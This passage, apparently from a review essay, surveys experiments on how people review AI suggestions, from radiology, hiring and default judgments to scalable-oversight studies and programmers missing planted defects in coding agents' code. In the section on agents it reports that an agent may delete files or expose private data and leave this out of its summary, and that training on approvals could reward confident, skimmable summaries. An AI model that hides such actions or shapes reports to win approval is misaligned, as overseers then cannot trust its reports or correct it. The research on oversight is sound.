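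To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines both sources of information correctly. They work with odds, meaning the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds without the AI

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how likely its prediction would be if the finding were present divided by how likely it would be if the finding were absent. The ideal reader gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own reading (d). For the radiologists, the best-fitting values were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI far less weight than their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

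Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 10%, and the AI then gives a prediction that is ten times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. An ideal reader would raise the estimate to 53%. With the weights that fit the experiment, the radiologist raises it to only 21%.

Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make radiologists less accurate, because moving an estimate slightly in the right direction still improves it. The harm from uncertain predictions therefore needs another explanation. The one that best fits the data is that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, and the AI gives one patient a 30% probability of having it. Taken alone, the 30% is a reason for more concern. But a radiologist who has looked at the image has already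 seen the faint shadow that may have prompted the prediction, and shouldn't count it twice. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, an ideal reader would on average have lowered their estimate, but the radiologists raised theirs.

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave too little weight to the AI in general, but they also let its uncertain predictions lead them in the wrong direction, so the study is only partly a counterexample to automation bias. Telling them to trust the AI more would help with the first mistake but could worsen the second. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment better, a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

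A later analysis of the same data, which they cite, found that a radiologist's experience did not reliably predict whether the AI helped. This could be consistent with the mammography experiment. Experts who resist wrong advice may resist correct advice just as strongly, so the benefit and the harm could cancel out over a normal mix of cases.

### Hiring decisions that are wrong only as a pattern

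Biased hiring recommendations may contain no error that a careful reviewer could find, unlike a grade of 5 for work that deserves 8. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to choose applicants for a range of jobs. The suitable applicants differed in race but had equally good CVs. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one racial group.

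When participants chose without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, they selected the racial groups at equal rates. When the AI was severely biased, they followed it in about 90% of cases. Some participants were open to being influenced by the recommendations even though they thought poorly of them.

The applicants were equally qualified, so even a participant who checked both CVs thoroughly would have had no reason to reject any one recommendation. The 90% is therefore not an under-correction rate like those for mammograms. The harm comes from favouring one group over many decisions. A recruiter who approves 20 recommendations one at a time may never notice which group the recommendations favour, but could see it by counting the approvals afterwards. The result is convincing because the unaided group showed no such preference, which indicates that the AI introduced it.

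The researchers also tested a countermeasure by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening applicants. This sorting task uses reaction times to measure how closely a person links two ideas, in this case race and status. Participants who took it were 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. That gain is useful for a short exercise but modest compared with the influence of a severely biased AI, and the exercise addresses reviewers' own associations rather than their habit of accepting the AI's suggestions.

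### Law students who gained from an imperfect assistant

If a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can find for the creditor by default. Someone at the court should first check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements, because no opponent will point out any defects. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with judges and attorneys from the Superior Court of Los Angeles to build an assistant for this check (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). For each requirement, a language model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites lines or tables from the case file, which the reviewer can open on the original page.

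The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then up to ten minutes for each of 12 real cases. They randomly assigned students to work with or without it, using the unaided students as the baseline. The researchers did not plant the assistant's mistakes. They treated the majority verdict of three trained annotators as correct, but the annotators disagreed often enough that a few of the assistant's supposed mistakes may not have been mistakes.

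Students with the assistant judged the requirements more accurately than students alone, by 5.3 percentage points, and worked about 26% faster. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students with the assistant.

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. By my calculation from the published rates, the 204 unaided reviews caught about 67 of 89 defects, and the 204 assisted ones about 75. Students wrongly marked roughly 143 requirements as unmet without the assistant and 76 with it. The assistant seems to have reassured students who would otherwise have overlooked a document and assumed it was missing. Most of the extra defects students caught involved one requirement, that the creditor not ask for more than the original complaint did.

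Assisted students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but unaided students tended to judge those items correctly more often, so the wrong recommendations misled some people. These losses were smaller than the gains from right recommendations because the assistant was wrong on only about 7% of items.

On these figures, the students added little to the assistant's accuracy. Accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of about 93%, and the extra percentage point from human review was not statistically significant. If the students caught 60% of the wrong recommendations, they corrected about four errors in every 100 items and must have introduced about three of their own to finish at 94%. That exchange could still be worthwhile for a court if letting a defective claim through does more harm than questioning a sound one.

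### What goes with deference and with too little use of advice

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from their comparison groups.

| Comparison | Experiments | What the difference includes |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong suggestion from a person | Goulas and colleagues | Only the effect of the AI label |
| Right suggestions | Dratsch and colleagues; the trial in Pakistan | Errors that wrong advice caused, plus the loss of right advice |
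| No suggestion | Agarwal and colleagues; Worledge and colleagues; Wilson and colleagues | The effect of having the AI at all |

The results also depend on how often the AI was wrong. The system in the mammography experiment was wrong on 30% of images. If it had been wrong on only 2%, the radiologists might well have done better overall with its help, and a paper reporting that improvement could have described the same readiness to accept suggestions as appropriate reliance.

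Some of the differences in behaviour are probably real, and one likely cause is how easy a suggestion is to check. A law student could open the cited page and compare a date, and the students' largest gains came on requirements that otherwise meant searching through many pages. A radiologist who sees a suggested category gets no help in verifying it and has to rely on skill, which would explain why experience mattered so much there. The Greek teachers don't fit this explanation well, because they had the correct answers marked in front of them and still ended up well short of the fair grade. Perhaps they saw the grade as theirs to decide and the marked answers as only one consideration, which is possible with a disputed grade but not with a missing signature.

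The form of the advice may also matter. People can adopt a single category or score without further thought, but to use a probability of 30% they have to work out what it adds to their existing opinion, and most people are bad at this. That could be why the radiologists given probabilities tended to use the AI too little and those given a ready-made category tended to use it too much. This is only a plausible guess, because the two experiments also differed in the type of scan and the frequency of errors, and the mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions.

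Knowing the particular task seems to protect people from AI errors more than professional standing does. Although the physicians in Pakistan were qualified doctors who had taken a course in AI, the planted errors still led them to get many diagnoses wrong. The law students had never reviewed a debt case, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes after 80 minutes of training, with a checklist, citations and up to ten minutes per case. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per case, which may not be enough to open the cited pages.

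## Experiments on checking answers and code from language models

The assistant for default judgments split each case into seven yes-or-no requirements and cited pages for its recommendations, so a law student could check one point at a time. Most work from language models doesn't come in this form. A long essay or program can be wrong in many places, and the reviewer seldom has the right answers to compare it with.

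### Why long answers and agents' work are harder to check

Suppose a gym asks an AI for a program that adds up what each member owes. The program runs and the totals look right, but it ignores refunds, so a member who paid for a class and got the money back is still recorded as having paid. Nothing on the screen reveals the error, because the totals are correct for everyone who never had a refund. To find it, the reviewer has to think of refunds and then either check whether the code handles them or try an example that includes one. Most of the reviewer's work here is figuring out what to check, unlike with the emissions screen, where the question was about one number.

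Reviewers therefore look for signs of quality that are quicker to judge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which people took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced software developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often give the right result, but language models can write false text as fluently as true text.

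AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps with little human involvement, are also hard to review. An agent may delete a file or expose private data on the way to a good result and leave this out of its closing summary. The full record of its reasoning, plans and commands can be too long for anyone to read while the agent is working. Some agents ask for permission before they act, but Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people see so many requests that they stop reading them.

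### Help that made people better where the model was right

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions resemble the work of supervising an AI, such as judging whether an agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. For each question, three people answered alone, three with one kind of AI assistance and three with another. The most common answer in each group counted as that group's answer.

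In the first kind of assistance, Anthropic's Sonnet model gave up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. Raters saw them in random order, with the model's top answer unmarked. Shi and colleagues hoped that seeing alternatives would help people recognise when the top answer was wrong.

The second kind, iterative subtask delegation, was meant to focus people's effort on the parts that were hard for the model. Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered each several times. If its answers to a smaller question mostly agreed, it filled in that answer as a suggestion the rater could edit. The rater answered the remaining parts, and Gemini then either split up what was still unsettled or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

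Overall accuracy barely changed, but Shi and colleagues found large changes in opposite directions when they separated the questions the model got right by itself from those it got wrong. The figures for questions the model got right are approximate because they combine several published results.

| Raters | Model right | Model wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (questions sorted by Sonnet's answers) | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
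| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Alone (questions sorted by Gemini's answers) | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Sonnet was right on about two-thirds of the questions, so a 7-point gain in accuracy on those almost cancelled a 16-point loss on the rest. If it had been right on 90% of the questions, the same gain and loss would have raised overall accuracy by about 5 points. The method would then have looked successful on average, even though people were still correcting far fewer of the model's errors.

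Assisted raters went wrong on 79% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. This is not an under-correction rate, because some raters gave a wrong answer of their own, and people working alone got 63% of the same questions wrong. The assistance can explain at most the 16-point difference. Voting probably made that difference larger than the effect on each person, as in Schroeder and colleagues' labelling experiment. If each rater's chance of being right on a yes-or-no question fell from 41% to 29%, the majority's accuracy would fall from 37% to 21%.

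The loss is most worrying on the agents' plans. Raters recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans when working alone, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. They got better at recognising safe plans, but someone who uses human review to stop dangerous actions would probably not accept missing more unsafe plans in exchange.

Neither method worked as intended. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a person had preferred. Both rates are worse than chance. The raters never saw the model's ranking, so they could not have been deferring to it. Perhaps the reasons for the top-ranked answer were more persuasive, or perhaps people were prone to the same errors as the model.

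The subtasks were meant to divide the work between people and Gemini, but they often left people with nothing to do except review Gemini's suggestions. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them.

### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues warn that the comparison was not randomised. They ran the three conditions as separate studies on Prolific, and their records don't establish that people were assigned to them at random. The people who worked alone may have been more careful to begin with. Only 11 people made all the unaided judgements on the agents' plans, about 175 each, so two or three unusually good reviewers could have produced much of the difference on plans.

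On the factual and cultural questions, the advice people saw also came from a different setup than the answers used to sort the questions. Shi and colleagues scored the models with web search on, but the versions that helped raters had no search. Some raters must therefore have seen a wrong suggestion on a question counted as one the model got right, or the reverse. This probably does more to reduce the contrast in the table than to create it.

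The mismatch matters most for one set of 300 factual questions, on which accuracy fell by 26 points when raters saw Sonnet's candidates. Without that set, overall accuracy with the candidates would have risen by about one point instead of falling slightly. But the mismatch probably explains only part of the loss on the questions Sonnet got wrong. Assisted groups gave about 220 fewer right answers on those questions, while the net loss on the 300 factual questions was only about 80.

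*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), reports a milder result. In its experiment, people saw the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on questions where the model had little confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant. People didn't become worse at correcting errors, but nearly all the benefit came from accepting good suggestions.

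Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into subtasks. This helped people answer reading comprehension and factual questions, but they then got none of the questions about deception right. The subtasks seem to have directed them to what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively. Shi and colleagues later had the model explain how each part related to the overall question.

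### What people could add to a model's answers

People and models often fail on different questions, so a method that always picked the better answer would beat both. In Shi and colleagues' data, unaided groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always picking the right answer when either had it would therefore score 78.0%, which is Sonnet's 65.3% plus the 12.7% that the groups got right and Sonnet missed. Pairing a person with a model gave a higher maximum score than pairing Sonnet with Gemini, whose mistakes overlapped more.

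This ceiling overstates the unused potential. Reaching it requires knowing which answer is right, and anyone who knew that would need neither the person nor the model. The ceiling also includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no question, someone tossing a coin would get the right answer on about half of the model's errors, so some of the 12.7% probably reflects luck that no method could exploit.

Shi and colleagues used confidence to choose between the two answers, to try to get closer to the ceiling. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the results, the combined answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Confidence was too weak a guide to which answer was right. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right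 one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When agreement among the human raters is the measure, the figure is 64%.

### Questioning the model and searching online

The raters in these experiments could read the model's answers but had limited ways to test them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people more time and tools. Their work is part of research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems whose answers draw on more knowledge than those people have.

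In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated how likely they thought each answer was, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave their probabilities again. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time, and chose the questions so that its direct answer was right on three of the four. They also suggested ways to catch errors, such as restarting the conversation and asking again.

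Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answer every time. They answered correctly on 72 (38%) of the 192 questions where that answer was wrong, and on about 82% of the rest. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model's replies had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies, worked out the answer from information in them, or did both.

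Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other participants, and the difference was not significant. They were more accurate on the questions where the model's direct answer was wrong. If the whole difference came from those questions, which were a quarter of the total, accuracy on them differed by roughly 16 points.

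That result comes from an unplanned analysis, and it may not mean that people became better judges. Those who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the researchers found no significant sign that they distinguished better between its right and wrong answers. Greater caution alone could turn some wrong answers into right ones without reversing many right ones. However, these participants were also more hesitant about a model that was usually right, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall.

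People in the second study had much more opportunity to check. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants first read an answer and explanation from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by the same model.

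The list didn't help. Participants who had it got 73% of questions right, and those without it got 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the list may have wasted some of the participants' time.

People were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the later part of the study, where they earned an extra $15 for every right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer to a legal question may state several rules correctly before misapplying one, and each rule a person confirms online can make the whole answer seem sounder.

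But a misleading source could also have this effect on someone with no prior belief. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how often people who never saw the model's answer reached the same wrong one. Ten people who worked with web search alone got 73% right, about the same as everyone else, and two of them outscored all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers. However, the group was tiny, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

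### An earlier success and its likely explanation

Recchia and colleagues had expected people and the model to do better together because of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who could talk to a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone on exam-style questions from many subjects and on questions about long texts. The results suggested that non-experts could get reliable answers from an unreliable model by questioning it.

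When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people sent more messages before giving a wrong answer to an exam question than before giving a right one, with averages of 5.6 and 4.5. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants followed a simple rule, answering by themselves when they knew the subject and otherwise accepting the model's answer. In this way, a person and a model together can do better than either alone without anyone detecting an error in the model's reasoning. The advantage would then shrink as models learn what previously only the people knew.

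This explanation is plausible but far from proved. People probably ask more about hard questions, so longer conversations would be associated with more wrong answers even if the questioning helped. It also doesn't account for the questions about long texts, where the number of messages made no difference. Recchia and colleagues' first study is better evidence, because it used subjects in which participants had little knowledge to contribute, and the advantage disappeared.

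GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 of 2023 are now very old models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. The results are probably too optimistic in one respect because of the models' age. Participants in the first study often caught errors because the model contradicted itself, and Recchia and colleagues point out that this would fail with a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. But newer models may also provide better evidence for a person to check, and we can't tell from the study how much that would help.

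### Programmers checking a coding agent

Reviewers can check code by running it, which they can't do with legal answers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers use this advantage. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, including the refund program described above. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, a deliberately planted error that the tests didn't catch.

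Participants had to get a passing result before they could hand in the code. The researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing didn't guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so their ratings would have been little help in finding the bad code.

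In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed an error, they had checked something beyond the supplied tests. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of these checks got.

| What the participant did | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
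| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following all these steps. In 29 of the 43 misses, they reran the example from the instructions or asked the agent to check its own work, but never checked anything specific to the task.

Reviewers who check a program by running it learn only about the cases they try. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a gym's timetable, but it also merged classes when one started exactly as another ended. A participant could try a dozen timetables without seeing an error if none included such classes. Only one of the 12 people given this defect fixed it. Nine of 12 fixed a defect involving refunds in a billing program, perhaps because refunds are an obvious thing to test there.

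In five cases, participants ran an example that exposed the defect but didn't notice that the output was wrong. To catch a defect this way, reviewers have to know what the correct output should be, whereas an automated test reports the failure for them.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that slower checking works better. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), which fits with stopping to read and think. Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people.

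### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected people to check more carefully after seeing the agent fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert, but that a single success may undo this.

The 9% comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It is also lower than their explanation predicts. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects when the visible failure had not yet occurred in that round of tasks, so the rate should have returned to about that level if the extra alertness had merely worn off. Either a success after a failure makes people more trusting than they were to begin with, or these six people did badly for some other reason. Chance seems likely to have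 played a part, although the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

The overall figure of 39% is also uncertain. It depends on six defects, each seen by only 11 or 12 people, and the rate for single defects ranged from 8% to 75%. Harder or easier defects could have produced a very different figure. The experiment also had no group that wrote the code without an agent, so we can't tell how many errors the agent's help added to the finished code. In a company, a colleague or a second AI would often review the code again before anyone used it.

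### Whether the design of agents weakens oversight

In a position paper that reports no new experiment, Mitchell and colleagues argue that this kind of failure results from how developers build agents. They think developers measure success by speed and completed tasks, and leave users to supervise with unsuitable tools. An agent presents its work in its own order and at its own pace, then asks for approval without helping the user see what deserves attention.

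They also make a stronger claim, that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at supervising. A programmer who no longer writes code loses the skill needed to judge it, much as Bainbridge warned about plant operators in 1983. Developers may make this worse if they count approvals as successes when training the next version. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could favour such summaries whether or not the work behind them is sound.

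The experiments give the first claim some support. Gemini's filled-in subtasks left raters little to do but approve, and assisted raters corrected fewer errors. The coding agent's passing tests gave programmers a reason to stop checking. But none of the researchers compared two designs of the same agent, so they can't say how many errors a better design would have prevented. Design can also help reviewers, since students who used the court assistant in Los Angeles caught slightly more defects than students without it.

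These experiments offer less evidence that supervision wears people down. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved during the session, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They didn't become more likely to do extra checks, but more of the checks led them to the defect. Participants who often used AI agents in their own work also did no worse than those who rarely did, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

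Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The programmers' improvement supports the objection more than Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. But the programmers improved after the researchers who tested them had shown them how they did, and one participant said this feedback had made them suspect a trap in the questions. Programmers at work may not learn for months, if ever, that they approved a silent defect.

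An experiment lasting an hour or two can't show whether people lose their skills over a year. Dissanayake and colleagues held preliminary interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI. Others said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake, which may be a sensible use of their time. To test whether relying on AI erodes skills, researchers would have to follow programmers who use agents and similar programmers who don't, and give both groups the same faulty code at the start and again many months later.

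## Experiments that vary how often the AI is wrong

Researchers made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of the mammography experiment and 57% of the scored suggestions wrong in the emissions experiment. A system in real use may be wrong in one case out of a hundred, and reviewers who rarely see errors may check for them less carefully.

Researchers plant so many errors to reduce the number of reviews they need. Collecting 500 decisions about wrong suggestions takes about 50,000 reviews if 1% of suggestions are wrong, but 1,000 if half are. However, the under-correction rates from such experiments may not hold where errors are rare. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites the AI system's error rate in the mammography experiment as one reason not to apply the experiment's figures directly to practice.

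### Looking for something that is seldom there

The clearest evidence that rarity causes misses comes from research on visual search, most of which did not involve AI. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, and they were much quicker to decide that no tool was there.

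A reviewer of AI suggestions is searching for the wrong ones. If reviewers behaved like these searchers, improving an AI from 50% wrong to 1% wrong would cut its errors fiftyfold, but missed errors would fall only about twelvefold, from 35 to 3 per 1,000 suggestions. Missed errors would fall less because reviewers would miss a larger share of the errors that remained.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine cases of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the cases read during the study had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

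The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), though that difference was not significant. They may therefore have raised their threshold, requiring more evidence before reporting a cancer. The rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, so the radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancers from normal cases in the clinic, but 50 cancers are too few to settle this. The two settings also differed in ways other than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because the radiologists had more reason to try hard when they thought the patients were real.

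A particular kind of error can be rare even when errors overall are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI that is wrong on 5% of suggestions might make one particular mistake only once in 1,000 suggestions, and a reviewer used to its common mistakes could easily miss the rare one.

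Rare targets are not always missed more often. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Other researchers found that people could catch their mistakes when allowed to correct their last response, which suggests that some misses come from answering too fast. Rarity may therefore matter less for a swapped digit than for an error that takes a long search to find.

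### Monitoring a machine that behaves consistently

Reviewers also form expectations about the machine. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the other group at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

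*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment with the same design and 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, and the routine caught either 14 of them (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). The researchers told participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed. After the fourth block, people with the alternating routine caught more than 80% of its misses, while people with the constant routine continued to catch a low percentage. When the routine stopped working for the last 20 minutes, people who had used the constant routine improved but still did worse than the other group.

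People whose routine had constant reliability did no better when it missed seven malfunctions per block than when it missed two. There were only about six people at each level, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the less often a machine fails, the more careless people become. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that people would form an early, settled view of a machine whose reliability never changed, and would stay more open to revising their view of one whose reliability varied.

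The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, likewise finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who only reviews suggestions may therefore be less prone to complacency than a clerk who approves them between phone calls.

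Even with the better routine in these experiments, people missed one malfunction in eight. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) tested more realistic levels of reliability, including a single failure over three sessions. High reliability severely impaired people's monitoring, and their monitoring of highly reliable systems got worse with experience. People who reported more trust in the automation monitored it less well.

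Some evidence suggests a similar pattern with AI advice. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no rates, so readers can't tell from it how large the effect was.

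### Heart sounds and an AI that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) changed an AI's error rate while doctors and final-year medical students were using it. The 48 participants, 18 of them students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its answers by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

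Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The other half listened and gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. The researchers expected the second procedure to help people catch errors.

| | First ten recordings | Last ten recordings |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 90% | 0% |
| Accuracy of all participants with the AI | 81% | 58% |
| Participants who saw the AI's answer first | – | 65% |
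| Participants who answered before seeing it | – | 52% |

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58% in the last ten recordings. The AI was wrong on all ten and there were only two possible answers, so participants accepted 42% of its wrong answers in that block. The fall in accuracy does not show that they became less watchful. Someone who accepted 42% of wrong suggestions and rejected 16% of right ones throughout would produce both accuracy figures, because the AI was wrong more often in the last block.

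Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks. From the second block on, participants' final answers were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than the unaided answers. In the last block, the AI's suggestions were all wrong, so those who answered first must have lost accuracy by switching from right answers to the AI's.

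The experiment is better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it made people worse. The difference between the two procedures varied significantly across the blocks, but the groups did not differ significantly overall. Comparing the 65% and 52% directly, using the published standard deviations, gives a p-value of about 0.09.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed one. Participants had no answer key, so they could detect the decline only by noticing that they disagreed with the AI more often. A doctor who is right 75% of the time unaided, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about three of the first ten recordings, between four and five of the next ten, five of the third ten, and seven or eight of the last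 ten. The early increases are small enough to look like chance.

A doctor who starts to disagree with the AI more often also has to decide whether the AI or their own judgement is getting worse. Participants who answered first became less confident in their own answers, even though these were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI's, but they call this interpretation tentative.

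In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so the block does not isolate the effect of the AI's accuracy. The AI's accuracy also always declined in the same order. A fair test of error frequency would give separate groups the same wrong suggestions among different numbers of right ones.

### Whether the first errors matter most

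People who see an AI fail at the start may review it differently from people who see the same failures later. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system's weaknesses early made significantly fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they also underestimated what the system could do. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) summarises the same study as finding that people who saw the system's strengths first were more prone to automation bias and made more errors.

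Showing people an AI's mistakes at the start therefore carries a risk. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), which tested a training exercise in debugging an AI, warns against leaving users with a bad first impression, because people who underestimate a system may rely on it too little.

The emissions experiment found no such effect from its first three suggestions, perhaps because the many wrong suggestions that followed outweighed any first impression. In the coding experiment, people were more alert after a visible failure, but a single success seemed to undo this, which would make the latest result matter more than the first. A first impression probably lasts longest when people recognise the early errors and see little afterwards to change their minds.

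### When it is reasonable to check less

Checking less as errors become rarer can be sensible. Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and always finds any error, the AI is wrong on one suggestion in 200, and a missed error takes 5 hours to fix later. Skipping the check then adds an average of 1.5 minutes of repair time per suggestion, which is less than the 3 minutes the check would take, so it saves time for both the reviewer and the employer.

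Now suppose that one error in 100 is a disaster that wastes 1,000 hours, and that 100 reviewers each handle 1,000 suggestions a year. If nobody checks, the employer can expect 495 ordinary errors and five disasters, and to lose 7,475 hours in all. Checking everything would take 5,000 hours. Yet about 95 of the 100 reviewers will go through the year without a disaster. Judging by their own experience, they are right to skip the checks, but if everyone skips them, the employer loses more time than checking would have taken.

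Even this result depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If they caught only 60%, checking would prevent 4,485 hours of harm but take 5,000 hours, so the employer would lose by requiring it.

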